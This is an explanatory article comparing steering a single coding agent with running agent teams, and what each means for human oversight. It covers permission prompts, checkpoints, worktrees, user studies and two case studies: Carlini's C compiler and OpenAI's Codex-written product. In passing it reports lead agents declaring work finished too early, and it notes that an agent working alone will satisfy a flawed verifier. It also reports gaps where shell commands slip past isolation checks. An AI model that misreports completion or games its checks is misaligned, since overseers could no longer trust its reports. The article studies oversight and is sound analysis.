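# Steering a coding agent versus running agent teams: what each means for human oversight

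## How coding agents are steered and how agent teams are run

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and rewrite old code, and a single task can take hours.

When coding agents work for a long time, a person has to decide how to keep control of the work. One way is to watch a single agent and correct it as it goes. Another is to set up an agent team, in which several agents work on parts of one project at the same time, with some way to divide the work and recombine it, and to judge the result at the end. A middle course is to let the agents work alone and hear from them only when a decision matters. The choice determines where the person's attention goes, and so which mistakes they can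 catch while those are still easy to fix. Much of the argument depends on mechanical details, such as exactly when an agent reads a correction and what that correction can no longer undo.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program called the harness turns it into an agent by carrying out its requests. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a cycle that starts when the harness sends the model the user's request and the rest of its context. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a request to open a file, or a final answer. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

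Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who wants failing tests fixed. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The tests serve as a verifier, an automatic check of whether the agent's work is right. All of this is one turn, which covers everything the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop. A turn can include dozens of actions, and the loop itself does not require a person to look at any of them.

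Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies bill by the token. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It fills up with the conversation, file contents and command output, and when Claude Code nears the limit, it condenses the conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a project file that every session loads.

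A permission prompt is a request that the user approve an action before the agent takes it, and a setting controls how often these prompts appear. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. Recent versions instead start interactive sessions in "auto" mode, where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Codex's default mode is also called "auto" but works differently. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the agent may edit files and run commands freely within its working directory but must ask before it touches anything outside that directory or uses the network. Settings under which an agent acts without permission prompts are generally called auto-approve, and Codex's full access setting is one example.

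An agent often delivers its finished work as a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before they are merged into the main codebase.

### A correction in the middle of a turn

Suppose an agent is reworking a software library, and the user notices that it is changing the library's API (application programming interface), the set of functions and formats through which other programs use it. The change will break those programs, so the user types "keep the existing API". Part of the agent's work is now wrong, but part is still useful. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case of this kind.

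Steering means sending an agent a correction or new instruction while it is still working, without restarting the task. In Claude Code, if the user types a correction and presses Enter while the agent is running a test suite, the tests still run to the end. The harness then passes the correction to the model before the model chooses its next step, within the same turn. If the agent is already writing its closing answer, no steps remain in that turn, so the message opens the next one.

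The delay therefore lasts as long as the running tool call. Other agents work in much the same way. In the coding agent Kiro, a correction takes effect at what Kiro's *Queue steering* calls "the next safe point". OpenClaw, an agent program that can run on top of Codex, likewise does not interrupt a tool call that has begun, according to its *Steering queue*. Waiting does little harm during a test run, but a correction meant to stop a script from rewriting two hundred files would take effect only after the script had finished.

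Interrupting an agent means stopping it before it has finished its turn. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, and the agent waits for a new instruction. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* also describes a key combination that moves running commands to the background, where they continue, and lets the model read the correction immediately. If the work cannot move to the background, the key combination interrupts the turn.

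Queuing a message is different from steering. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* says that a steered message goes to the Replit agent's active turn, while a queued one waits for the next. In Codex, Enter steers and Tab queues. "Once that's done, update the documentation" can wait for the end of the turn, but "keep the existing API" cannot, because by then the agent may have built everything on the new one. The word "queued" can be misleading, though, because Claude Code shows it on the screen even for a message that will reach the model within the current turn.

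OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a reference for programmers who build on Codex, specifies the limits of steering. A steering request adds text to the turn in progress and fails if no turn is active. It cannot change the model, the working directory or the sandbox policy, which sets what the agent can access. A user who decides mid-turn to remove the agent's network access therefore can't do this by steering, but can interrupt the turn and start another with tighter limits.

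Sending a correction also doesn't guarantee that it arrives in time. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that steered messages took effect only after the turn had ended. Vaughan's *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* describes a known fault that may cause corrections sent during a code review to be ignored until the review is over. OpenClaw warns developers that a message's presence in the conversation history doesn't prove that the model has read it. These are scattered reports about particular versions, but they give users reason to check that the agent's next step reflects the correction.

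#### What stops and what stays

If the user changes the plan while the model is writing, the server has to abandon one answer and begin another. Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how cleanly this happens in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Over 18 trials in which they aborted a request, the receiving program still got 170 tokens of the abandoned answer, because text already in transit kept arriving. Their fix gives each attempt a version number and discards output from outdated attempts.

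It also lets the revised attempt reuse earlier processing. A model has to process its whole context before it writes, and the project's files are the same whether or not the API changes, so the model doesn't have to process them again. In one test, the two measures together cut the median wait for the first token of the new answer from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds.

A server may keep working on an abandoned version after an ordinary abort. A user would hardly notice this after a single correction, but bursts of corrections are worse. Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes of a month-long coding-agent record containing 751 interruptions followed by a new task. With ordinary aborts, only three of the nine final versions of the work made any progress, because the server was still occupied with abandoned ones, whereas all nine made progress with version numbers. The test used the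 worst stretch of the record and an artificial prompt, so it shows how interruption can fail but gives little evidence of how often it does in Claude Code or Codex.

When a user steers a coding agent, the agent keeps most of its context, including the conversation, the files it has read and the test results, so steering can take less work than starting over.

Steering adds a message to the agent's context but doesn't change any files, so any function the agent has already renamed keeps its new name until somebody changes it back. "Keep the existing API" might lead the agent to restore the old names or only to stop changing more of them, so a user who wants the old names back needs to say so. Claude Code also saves a checkpoint at each user prompt and can rewind the files to that state, but Anthropic's guide to checkpoints lists large exceptions. A rewind undoes edits that the agent made with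 its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents, the helper agents described below. The shell exception matters here because a search-and-replace command is a natural way to rename a function across a project.

Rewinding also does not undo effects outside the machine, such as a database change, a message to another company's service or a new version already running on a live website. Anthropic relies on permission settings to control such actions, so a person can only stop them beforehand.

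### Ways to run agents in parallel

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* groups the options by who coordinates the work, which is also the useful grouping for studying oversight.

In the simplest arrangement, a person coordinates the agents by opening several sessions, giving each its own task and moving between them. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* tells engineers to split the work into tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another in a single session. Claude Code has a screen that lists every background session and marks those that need input. Codex gained a comparable dashboard on 20 August 2026. Before that, according to Vaughan's *The codex agents Dashboard* (2026), users had to remember which terminal tab held which session, and a finished agent could sit idle without anyone noticing.

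A subagent does a bounded job for a parent agent, working in its own context window and returning a summary. The main benefit, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, is that test logs and search results stay out of the parent's context, which leaves room for requirements and decisions. OpenAI recommends using subagents first for jobs that are mostly reading, and urges more care when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict. The parent learns about the subagent's work only from the summary, and a user who follows only the main conversation learns no more than the parent does. Codex users can see more by opening the subagent's thread.

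Anthropic calls the third arrangement agent teams. One session acts as the lead, which divides a task into parts, starts several workers (Anthropic calls them "teammates") to carry them out, and collects the results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how the agents coordinate. The lead writes tasks to a shared list, where each is marked pending, in progress or completed. A worker that finishes one task can claim another by itself, unless that task depends on unfinished work, and a file lock prevents two workers from claiming the same one. Workers can also message each other directly, so five of them can, for example, pursue rival explanations of a bug and try to refute one another.

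Anthropic recommends agent teams only for work that splits into independent parts, and suggests starting with three to five workers. For sequential steps or many edits to the same files, it recommends a single session or subagents. Teams also use far more tokens than a single session. The feature is experimental and off by default. Its listed problems include workers failing to mark tasks as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on them, and lead agents declaring the job finished too early.

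For bigger jobs, a script, instead of a model, can hold the plan and run many subagents through fixed stages in which they check each other's findings. Claude Code also has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents. Each opens its own pull request, so someone then has to read up to 30 of them.

#### Separate working copies

Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. The usual protection is a worktree, a feature of the version-control program Git. Anthropic's guide defines a worktree as a separate working directory with its own files and branch, which shares the project's history with the main copy. One agent can build a feature in its worktree while another fixes a bug in a second, and neither sees the other's unfinished edits. Somebody later merges the branches to combine the work.

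Worktrees do not isolate agents completely. Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from editing the main copy with its file-editing tools or pointing Git at it. But it does not track which files a shell command writes, so these checks miss a plain copy command that puts a file in the main directory. By design, if a user tells Claude Code in one worktree not to ask again about a certain command, the approval normally also covers every other worktree of the project. Anthropic's agent teams do not put workers in separate worktrees, so the lead or the user has to give each worker its own set of files.

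#### Where a person can step into a team

The user can still oversee and direct individual workers in a team. In Claude Code, the user can select any worker, read its full transcript, send it a message, interrupt its current turn or stop it altogether. Anthropic advises users to do so, since a team left alone too long is more likely to waste effort.

In an agent team, a correction typed to one worker reaches only that worker. Each worker starts with the project's rules file and a briefing from the lead, but not the lead's conversation. If the user told the lead to keep the existing API and the lead left that out of the briefing, the worker does not receive that instruction. To reach the whole team, an agent has to message each member separately. The user can steer any worker, but first has to know which ones need correcting.

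Permission prompts from all workers appear in the lead's session, so a person can answer them in one place. A worker cannot approve a prompt on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by passing the request to another worker. But workers start with the lead's permission mode, so if the lead runs with permission checks off, all of them do. Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance, because prompts from several workers soon become a nuisance. Workers can submit a plan for approval before they change any code, but Claude Code approves it automatically, without a review by the lead or a prompt to the user.

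### 5 February 2026

Steering became associated with OpenAI and agent teams with Anthropic on 5 February 2026, when the two companies released new models "within minutes of each other" (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described a model that users could steer like a colleague while it worked, "without losing context", and that reported its progress often enough for them to know when to step in. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* announced that Claude Code users could now assemble agent teams, and Anthropic accompanied this with an experiment in which parallel agents wrote a C compiler. In Fortune, Nolan's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) compared the two releases, presenting higher benchmark scores as OpenAI's news and agent teams as Anthropic's.

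The contrast between OpenAI's steering and Anthropic's agent teams was never quite accurate. Steering had appeared in Codex in mid-January, by Vaughan's account, and the February release made it the default. In its announcement, OpenAI also described people directing and supervising many agents in parallel, and it had released a desktop app for Codex three days before. Agent teams arrived as a research preview, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 brings 1M token context and agent teams*.

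The two companies' current documentation leaves little of the opposition standing.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an agent within its turn | Yes | Yes |
| Stop a turn before it ends | Yes | Yes |
| See several sessions on one screen | Yes, as a research preview | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Hand parts of a task to subagents | Yes, sometimes on the model's own initiative | Yes, when the user asks |
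| Let workers share a task list and message each other | Yes, experimental and off by default | OpenAI's guide has subagents report to the main agent |

The only real difference is in the last row, which covers how workers communicate with each other. A Codex user can run ten agents and read nothing until they finish, and a Claude Code user can spend an afternoon correcting a single agent. Evidence about steering or teams is therefore evidence about a way of working, whichever company's tool it came from.

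### Four moments of oversight

In either arrangement a person can exercise oversight at four moments.

The first is specification, which happens before the work starts. It includes the request, the project's rules file and any plan the user reads beforehand. Both tools have a mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without changing anything. With a team, the lead writes the briefings, so the user no longer controls part of the specification.

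Steering happens while the agent is working. It requires someone to watch, or at least check in at the right time, and to recognize from a stream of file edits and commands that something has gone wrong.

A permission prompt appears before a particular action. The software triggers it, so the person need not have been watching, but they have to judge a single command, perhaps with little idea of what led up to it. The prompt is their last chance to refuse an irreversible action.

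Review begins after the agent's turn ends. The user reads the changes or the pull request, tries the program, and either accepts the work or responds with pushback, meaning a correction, rejection or failure report. An agent can review the work first, and Codex has a command that starts a separate reviewer. In the API example, a user who waits until review to correct anything will find the new function names in every file, along with anything the agent has built on them.

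## The case for keeping a person in the task

People who think a developer should stay with a coding agent while it works give three reasons. First, developers often find out what they want only when part of the program exists. Second, a mistake is easier to fix before the agent has built on it. Third, someone must judge and maintain the code later, which is harder for a person who didn't follow how it was written. These reasons call for different amounts of watching, and some have better evidence than others.

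### Requirements that emerge with the work

Most benchmarks for coding agents assume that the request is complete. In SWE-bench, one of the best known, an agent receives a real bug report and has to produce a fix that passes the project's tests, without human input along the way. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests have led researchers to optimize for a situation rarely faced by working programmers, who delegate parts of a job, review the results and change their goals. They contend that, now that agents can solve hard problems alone, the main limit on their usefulness is how well people can communicate with, supervise and trust them. Their position paper relies mostly on other researchers' studies and on industry surveys.

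Wang and colleagues describe a common failure they call the "clarification spiral". The agent starts building without working out the user's unstated constraints, the user rejects the result and adds instructions, and the next attempt introduces new misunderstandings. They want agents to recognize control points, moments when the work could go more than one way, and ask the user to choose then, before carrying out the whole plan.

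*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks reconstructed from real coding sessions, starts from the premise that a user's first request can be far less complete than a benchmark task, with the remaining details spread over later messages. Agents seldom ask for those details. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

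A more capable model might infer an unstated constraint from the code, but not a preference the user hasn't formed yet. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent for chores such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Users' idea of a correct result often shifted as the agent worked, and some changed the plan after the agent had given its final answer. A developer seeing the first version of a screen is in much the same position, although the study's tasks didn't involve programming.

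The argument is weakest when the developer could have written down every requirement at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user, itself a language model, that reveals requirements gradually and criticizes the work. GPT 5.5 resolved 25.3% of the tasks with a simulator that gave requirements in groups, and 24.0% with one that spread them over more messages and criticized the work more closely. It took about 340 steps with the first simulator and 510 with the second. *SWE-INTERACT* suggests that the second simulator's closer criticism generally helps agents, but it did not raise GPT 5.5's score.

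### Mistakes that later work depends on

In the API example, restoring the old names takes a single edit right after the first change, but it becomes a long repair once other code depends on the new names.

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 Microsoft developers who used an agent on 33 open issues, mostly in projects they already knew. Some handed over the whole issue, while others split it into steps and checked each result before requesting the next. Those who worked in steps solved their issues more often, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this approach lets a person catch mistakes sooner. It also took more effort, with an average of 11.0 prompts per issue compared with 7.0. The developers chose their own approach, so the difference in success may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves. The model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is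 also long out of date.

These developers followed the agent live after 84% of their prompts but stopped it early after only 11%. The stepwise group got much of the benefit of steering by keeping each task small, so they could correct a mistake between turns before much depended on it.

It is harder to say how much an early correction saves. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot agent. Developers merged 78% of the pull requests where someone had asked the agent for more work, and 62% of the rest. But these requests were mostly pushback on a finished first attempt rather than early corrections, and developers may not bother to correct a pull request they have given up on.

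The same study also provides evidence against this argument. After the first human comment, the agent's next run was 20.8 cycles of its loop and 8.4 minutes shorter than its initial run, so late repairs were often quick. However, many of the comments were small, focused requests. When Sohail and colleagues read 20 of the pull requests closely, they also found that some developers had assigned the same issue to Copilot again and had it open a new pull request, which is extra work that the length of a repair doesn't include.

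The developer Peter Steinberger describes a looser practice on his blog, steipete.me. He works alone on a codebase of about 300,000 lines, runs three to eight agents side by side and says they write practically all of his code. Before a change, he estimates its "blast radius", meaning how many files it will touch and how long it will take. If an agent runs past the estimate, he interrupts it, asks for a status report, and then redirects it, abandons the attempt or lets it continue. He prefers many small changes to several large ones, which are harder to separate and undo.

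This rule lets one person monitor several agents without reading everything they do. It fails when an agent goes wrong quickly, because the agent still finishes within the estimate. Steinberger's evidence is his own experience with gpt-5-codex, a 2025 model, and he gives no measurements.

### Code that someone has to understand

A developer who accepts code is usually responsible for it and may have to repair it months later. Several experienced programmers raised this concern in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). One said that agents let people who don't know what they are doing produce something that seems to work but is "kind of a nightmare to maintain".

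Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience. Each worked for 45 minutes on a task they chose and was then interviewed. The researchers also surveyed 99 developers with at least three years of experience. All 13 observed developers kept control of the implementation in some way. Nine, all working in fields they knew, reviewed every change the agent made. Three working in unfamiliar fields did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior, and two of them refused packages the agent proposed to install.

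The developers also controlled the design. Of the 11 who planned new features, eight wrote the plan themselves. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Survey respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time, and none said agents were suited to working completely on their own.

"Control" in this study covers more than steering. Developers exercised much of it before the agent started or after it stopped, through plans, small tasks and review. Only four of the 13 developers monitored the agent's reasoning so that they could step in. The study describes what experienced developers do but doesn't test whether their software is better for it. Its survey went to people active in AI projects on GitHub, and 6% of them answered. Huang and colleagues accept that better agents may reduce the need for line-by-line review, but they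 expect production software to still need human supervision.

There is less evidence that following the work leaves a developer with a better understanding of the code. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the stepwise developers read existing code themselves on 15 of 18 issues, against 9 of 15 for the others, but the researchers did not test what they had learned. Watching can even mislead people, since users in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task in a reasonable way. Following the work by reading the code probably helps a developer more than watching a list of steps.

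### Comparisons with agents working alone

Testing whether a person's presence improves the result requires running the same tasks with and without a person. Researchers have mostly made this comparison outside programming.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) had 99 people work with an agent on travel plans, analyses of data tables or the related-work sections of research papers, with 50 sessions per task. Person and agent could both edit the shared document at any time. An agent working alone also attempted each request, and users preferred the joint result 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages are of historical interest. People may also favor a result they helped to make.

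A smaller test in the same paper addresses steering more directly. Professional travel planners and data analysts tried two versions of one agent, one that let them step in whenever they liked and one that required them to alternate with it. With 20 comparisons for each kind of task, 70% favored the version that let them step in. The agent was identical in both, so the preference concerns the freedom to intervene, not human help in general. The travel plans scored only slightly higher, at 0.84 against 0.81 out of 1.

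*Magentic-UI* (2025) tested a lighter kind of involvement, again outside software development, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. The agent completed 30.3% of the questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each one. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but that figure understates the simulated user's involvement, because the user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions.

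*ProSoftArena* (2026), which includes tasks in the code editor VS Code, is the closest of these experiments to coding. At one level of difficulty, the model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 6.7% of tasks alone and 66.7% when a person could take over. Letting the model ask for help added little because it rarely asked. Someone who takes over does part of the task, so a useful comparison is how well people do without the agent. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 27 web tasks. People alone succeeded 89% of the time, a GPT-4o agent alone 48%, and the two together 95%, although the participants were three of the paper's authors.

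A person has plenty of room to help an agent that fails on at least half its tasks. The best current agents leave less room for help on well-specified problems, so the objections to keeping a person in the task are stronger than they were in 2024.

### Objections and replies

If every agent needs someone to follow it, output is limited to what one developer can keep up with, however many agents are available. A participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that the gap was shifting from what agents can do to how easily people can direct and supervise many of them at once.

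Few defenders of steering ask for constant watching. Steinberger looks closely only when an agent runs longer than expected, and 31 of the 99 developers in Huang and colleagues' survey used several agents. Wang and colleagues address the broader objection that AI will take over coding anyway. They reply that people will still have to specify and evaluate the work, because many decisions depend on taste or on knowledge that only a particular person has. This reply only partly supports keeping a person in the task, since someone who specifies the work beforehand and evaluates it afterwards need not be present in between.

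A person's correction can also be wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but false suggestion from the user, such as a mistaken diagnosis of a bug, to each task in existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench, the suggestions cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT 5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. Even if good advice always led to success, a developer who advised Claude Opus 4.8 on every one of these tasks would have to be right about 59% of the time to match the agent working alone, because good advice would raise the success rate by 10 points and bad advice would lower it by 14.5.

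Developers, though, tend to speak up when they see something going wrong, whereas Wu and colleagues put the bad advice into the coding requests before the agents had started work. Agents can also check the advice they get. Even when told to follow the false suggestion every time, they solved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because they ran tests and corrected themselves.

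The finding exposes a gap in how Wang and colleagues propose to measure steerability. Their formula compares what an agent does after an intervention with what the user meant it to do, so an agent could get a perfect score by carrying out a user's mistake. To be worth steering, an agent also has to object to bad advice. Wu and colleagues tested a general warning about misleading suggestions with three Gemini models on SWE-bench Verified, and it did little to protect them.

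Finally, frequent interruption might disrupt a plan that would have worked. In Collaborative Gym's tests with simulated users, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a travel plan within 30 steps 99% of the time when it worked alone, but 68% of the time when it could also exchange messages with the user. A version that first decided whether to act, speak or wait avoided much of this loss, delivering a plan 94% of the time. Its finished plans scored 0.68, against 0.58 for the agent working alone.

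For coding agents, the evidence is more anecdotal. Steinberger tells readers not to be afraid of stopping a model midway, because it is good at picking up where it left off. Steering is less disruptive than stopping because the model's turn continues. He also usually asks an agent for a status report before redirecting it, so he can leave it alone if it is slow but on the right track.

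## The case for letting agent teams run unattended

Some developers let agent teams run unattended mainly because a test added to the project checks every agent's work, in that run and in later ones, while a correction typed to one agent fixes only one piece of work. These developers put their effort into the specification, the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, and little into watching the agents.

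In the API example, the user could write a test that calls every public function by its existing name. An agent that renamed one would see the test fail and could restore the name within the same turn. The test would also catch a rename by a worker whose briefing from the lead never mentioned the API, and the user wouldn't have to find out which worker that was.

The OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo gives a similar example in an interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. An alert shows that some code lacks a timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply over the network. He asks Codex to add one and to add a rule to the project's documentation that every network call needs a timeout. Agents that write code then work from this rule, and agents that review code can check for it.

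A rule or a test usually takes longer to write than a correction, so it saves time only if the mistake would otherwise recur. A test that takes an hour to write saves time if it replaces more than a dozen five-minute corrections. A mistake is likely to recur that often when 16 agents work on a project for two weeks, but unlikely to when one agent works on it for an afternoon.

The approach also assumes that better preparation can prevent many mistakes. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) attributes many failures of coding agents to causes such as missing information about the codebase and weak checks, rather than to the model itself. If a person writes the missing information into the project once, they don't have to watch the agent and supply it each time the agent needs it.

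### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes an experiment that the company published alongside Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini wanted a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, 16 agents without internet access wrote about 100,000 lines of it in the programming language Rust. Carlini specified parts of the design, such as support for several types of processor, but left the agents to work out how to build them.

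A Claude Code session normally stops at some point and waits for the user. Carlini got around this by running each agent from a short script that started a new session with the same prompt whenever the previous one finished. In the prompt, he told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Because the script turned off permission prompts, each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. One agent accidentally ended its loop by killing the program that ran the script.

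The agents shared their work through Git. Each one copied the shared repository into its container and claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder of current tasks. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to pick a different one. After finishing a task, an agent merged the other agents' changes with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted the task's text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

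This team had no lead, unlike the agent teams that Claude Code users can set up, and its members couldn't message each other. Each agent chose its own work, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Every session began with an empty context window, so agents had instructions to keep progress notes up to date for later sessions. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

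Some agents had special roles. Language models often write functions that a project already has, so one agent looked for duplicate code and merged it. Another worked on the compiler's speed, and a third on the efficiency of the code the compiler produced. A fourth criticized the design from a Rust developer's point of view and restructured it, and a fifth maintained the documentation.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and on the feedback the agents got from them. An agent left alone works to pass whatever checks its verifier runs, so a flawed verifier leads it to solve the wrong problem. He collected test suites, wrote scripts for building existing programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a new kind of mistake.

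He also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. Long test output fills the context window, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest in log files. Agents have little sense of time and may spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Because the samples differed, the agents together covered more of the tests.

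### The Linux kernel and the GCC comparison

At first the work was easy to divide, because the test suite had hundreds of independent tests and each agent could work on a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program, such as SQLite or Lua, to compile.

The Linux kernel had no such natural divisions. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

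Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that already compiles Linux correctly. A large C program consists of many files that can be compiled separately, so two compilers can share the job. His new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files given to the agents' compiler. If it failed, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC and rebuild the kernel to narrow down where the fault lay.

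Suppose the agents' compiler handled 100 files in a failed build and one of them caused the failure. Compiling half of them with GCC instead shows which half contains the faulty file, and about seven rounds of halving will find it. Another agent starts with a different random selection and will probably find a different fault, so the two can work at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had processed two particular files together. The project used delta debugging to find these pairs, removing parts of a failing case until only those needed to cause the failure remained.

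After this change the agents could work on the kernel in parallel, and their compiler eventually handled all of the kernel's files. Carlini had noticed that the whole team was stuck and had given it a test that split one large failure into many small ones. The model and the number of agents stayed the same, and he did not tell any agent which bug to fix.

Carlini was therefore still correcting the agents, through the tests instead of messages. He did so again near the end of the project, when new features frequently broke old ones. He set up continuous integration, which tests each change automatically, and enforced its results more strictly so that agents couldn't add code that broke existing functions. He describes agent teams as working "without active human intervention", which is accurate for the individual tasks but not for the project as a whole.

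### Carlini's results and reservations

The finished compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. When Carlini gave the same project to the earlier Opus 4.5, it produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, so the result depended on the model as well as the environment.

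The compiler also has serious gaps. Linux needs some 16-bit code to start on x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs, and that code must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration. The compiler can't compile some projects. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations turned off, and its own Rust code is well below the standard of an expert's.

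Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. A strict test can reject a change that breaks something, but the agent still has to find one that doesn't. Newer models may have less trouble with this.

Carlini's other concern is less likely to fade as models improve. A person working alongside an agent can catch errors as they happen, but with an autonomous system it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, which he writes is rarely true. He used to work in penetration testing, attacking companies' products to find their weaknesses, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

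### A product without hand-written code

Carlini designed his compiler to test the limits of a model, and nobody depended on it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that people at OpenAI use every day. Lopopolo's team began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that no person would write any of the code. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, all written by Codex. In that time the team grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

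The figures are consistent if the team averaged about four engineers over the five months. They also show why the engineers stopped reading everything. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per request, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to keep up, not counting code that agents later replaced.

In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked, then had Codex add it. They gave each agent its own running copy of the product, along with its logs and performance data, so that it could reproduce a bug and check its own repair. They could then set a goal such as starting a service in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure whether it had succeeded.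 A single run sometimes lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep.

Lopopolo's team originally put its rules in one long instruction file, which took up too much of the context window and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks enforce the most important rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which others. When a check fails, its error message explains how to fix the problem, so the agent gets the instruction when it needs it.

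Agents also copied and spread the weaker patterns they found in existing code. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo presents this as a way to state human taste once and apply it to every line, though people still had to read enough bad code to know what rules to write.

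Human review of pull requests is optional in this project, and other agents do most of the reviewing. In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo says that most human review now happens after the code is merged. He compares his position to leading an organization of 500 engineers, where he would read a sample of the work to see what people were struggling with. A person must still approve a basic test of the application before each release.

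Two months later the team gave up even more control over individual agents. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts agents that crash or get stuck. On some OpenAI teams, merged pull requests rose sixfold within three weeks. Engineers could no longer redirect an agent mid-task, and some results missed the goal completely. The engineers responded by improving the tests, tools and documentation instead of fixing the results by hand.

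A failed attempt also takes little of the engineers' time. In the version of Symphony that Lopopolo describes to Latent Space, a person who rejects a pull request can have the system delete the work and start over. Before the next attempt, the engineers look for the cause of the failure and correct it. Someone watching the first attempt might have saved the useful part, but the team values that person's time more than the agent's.

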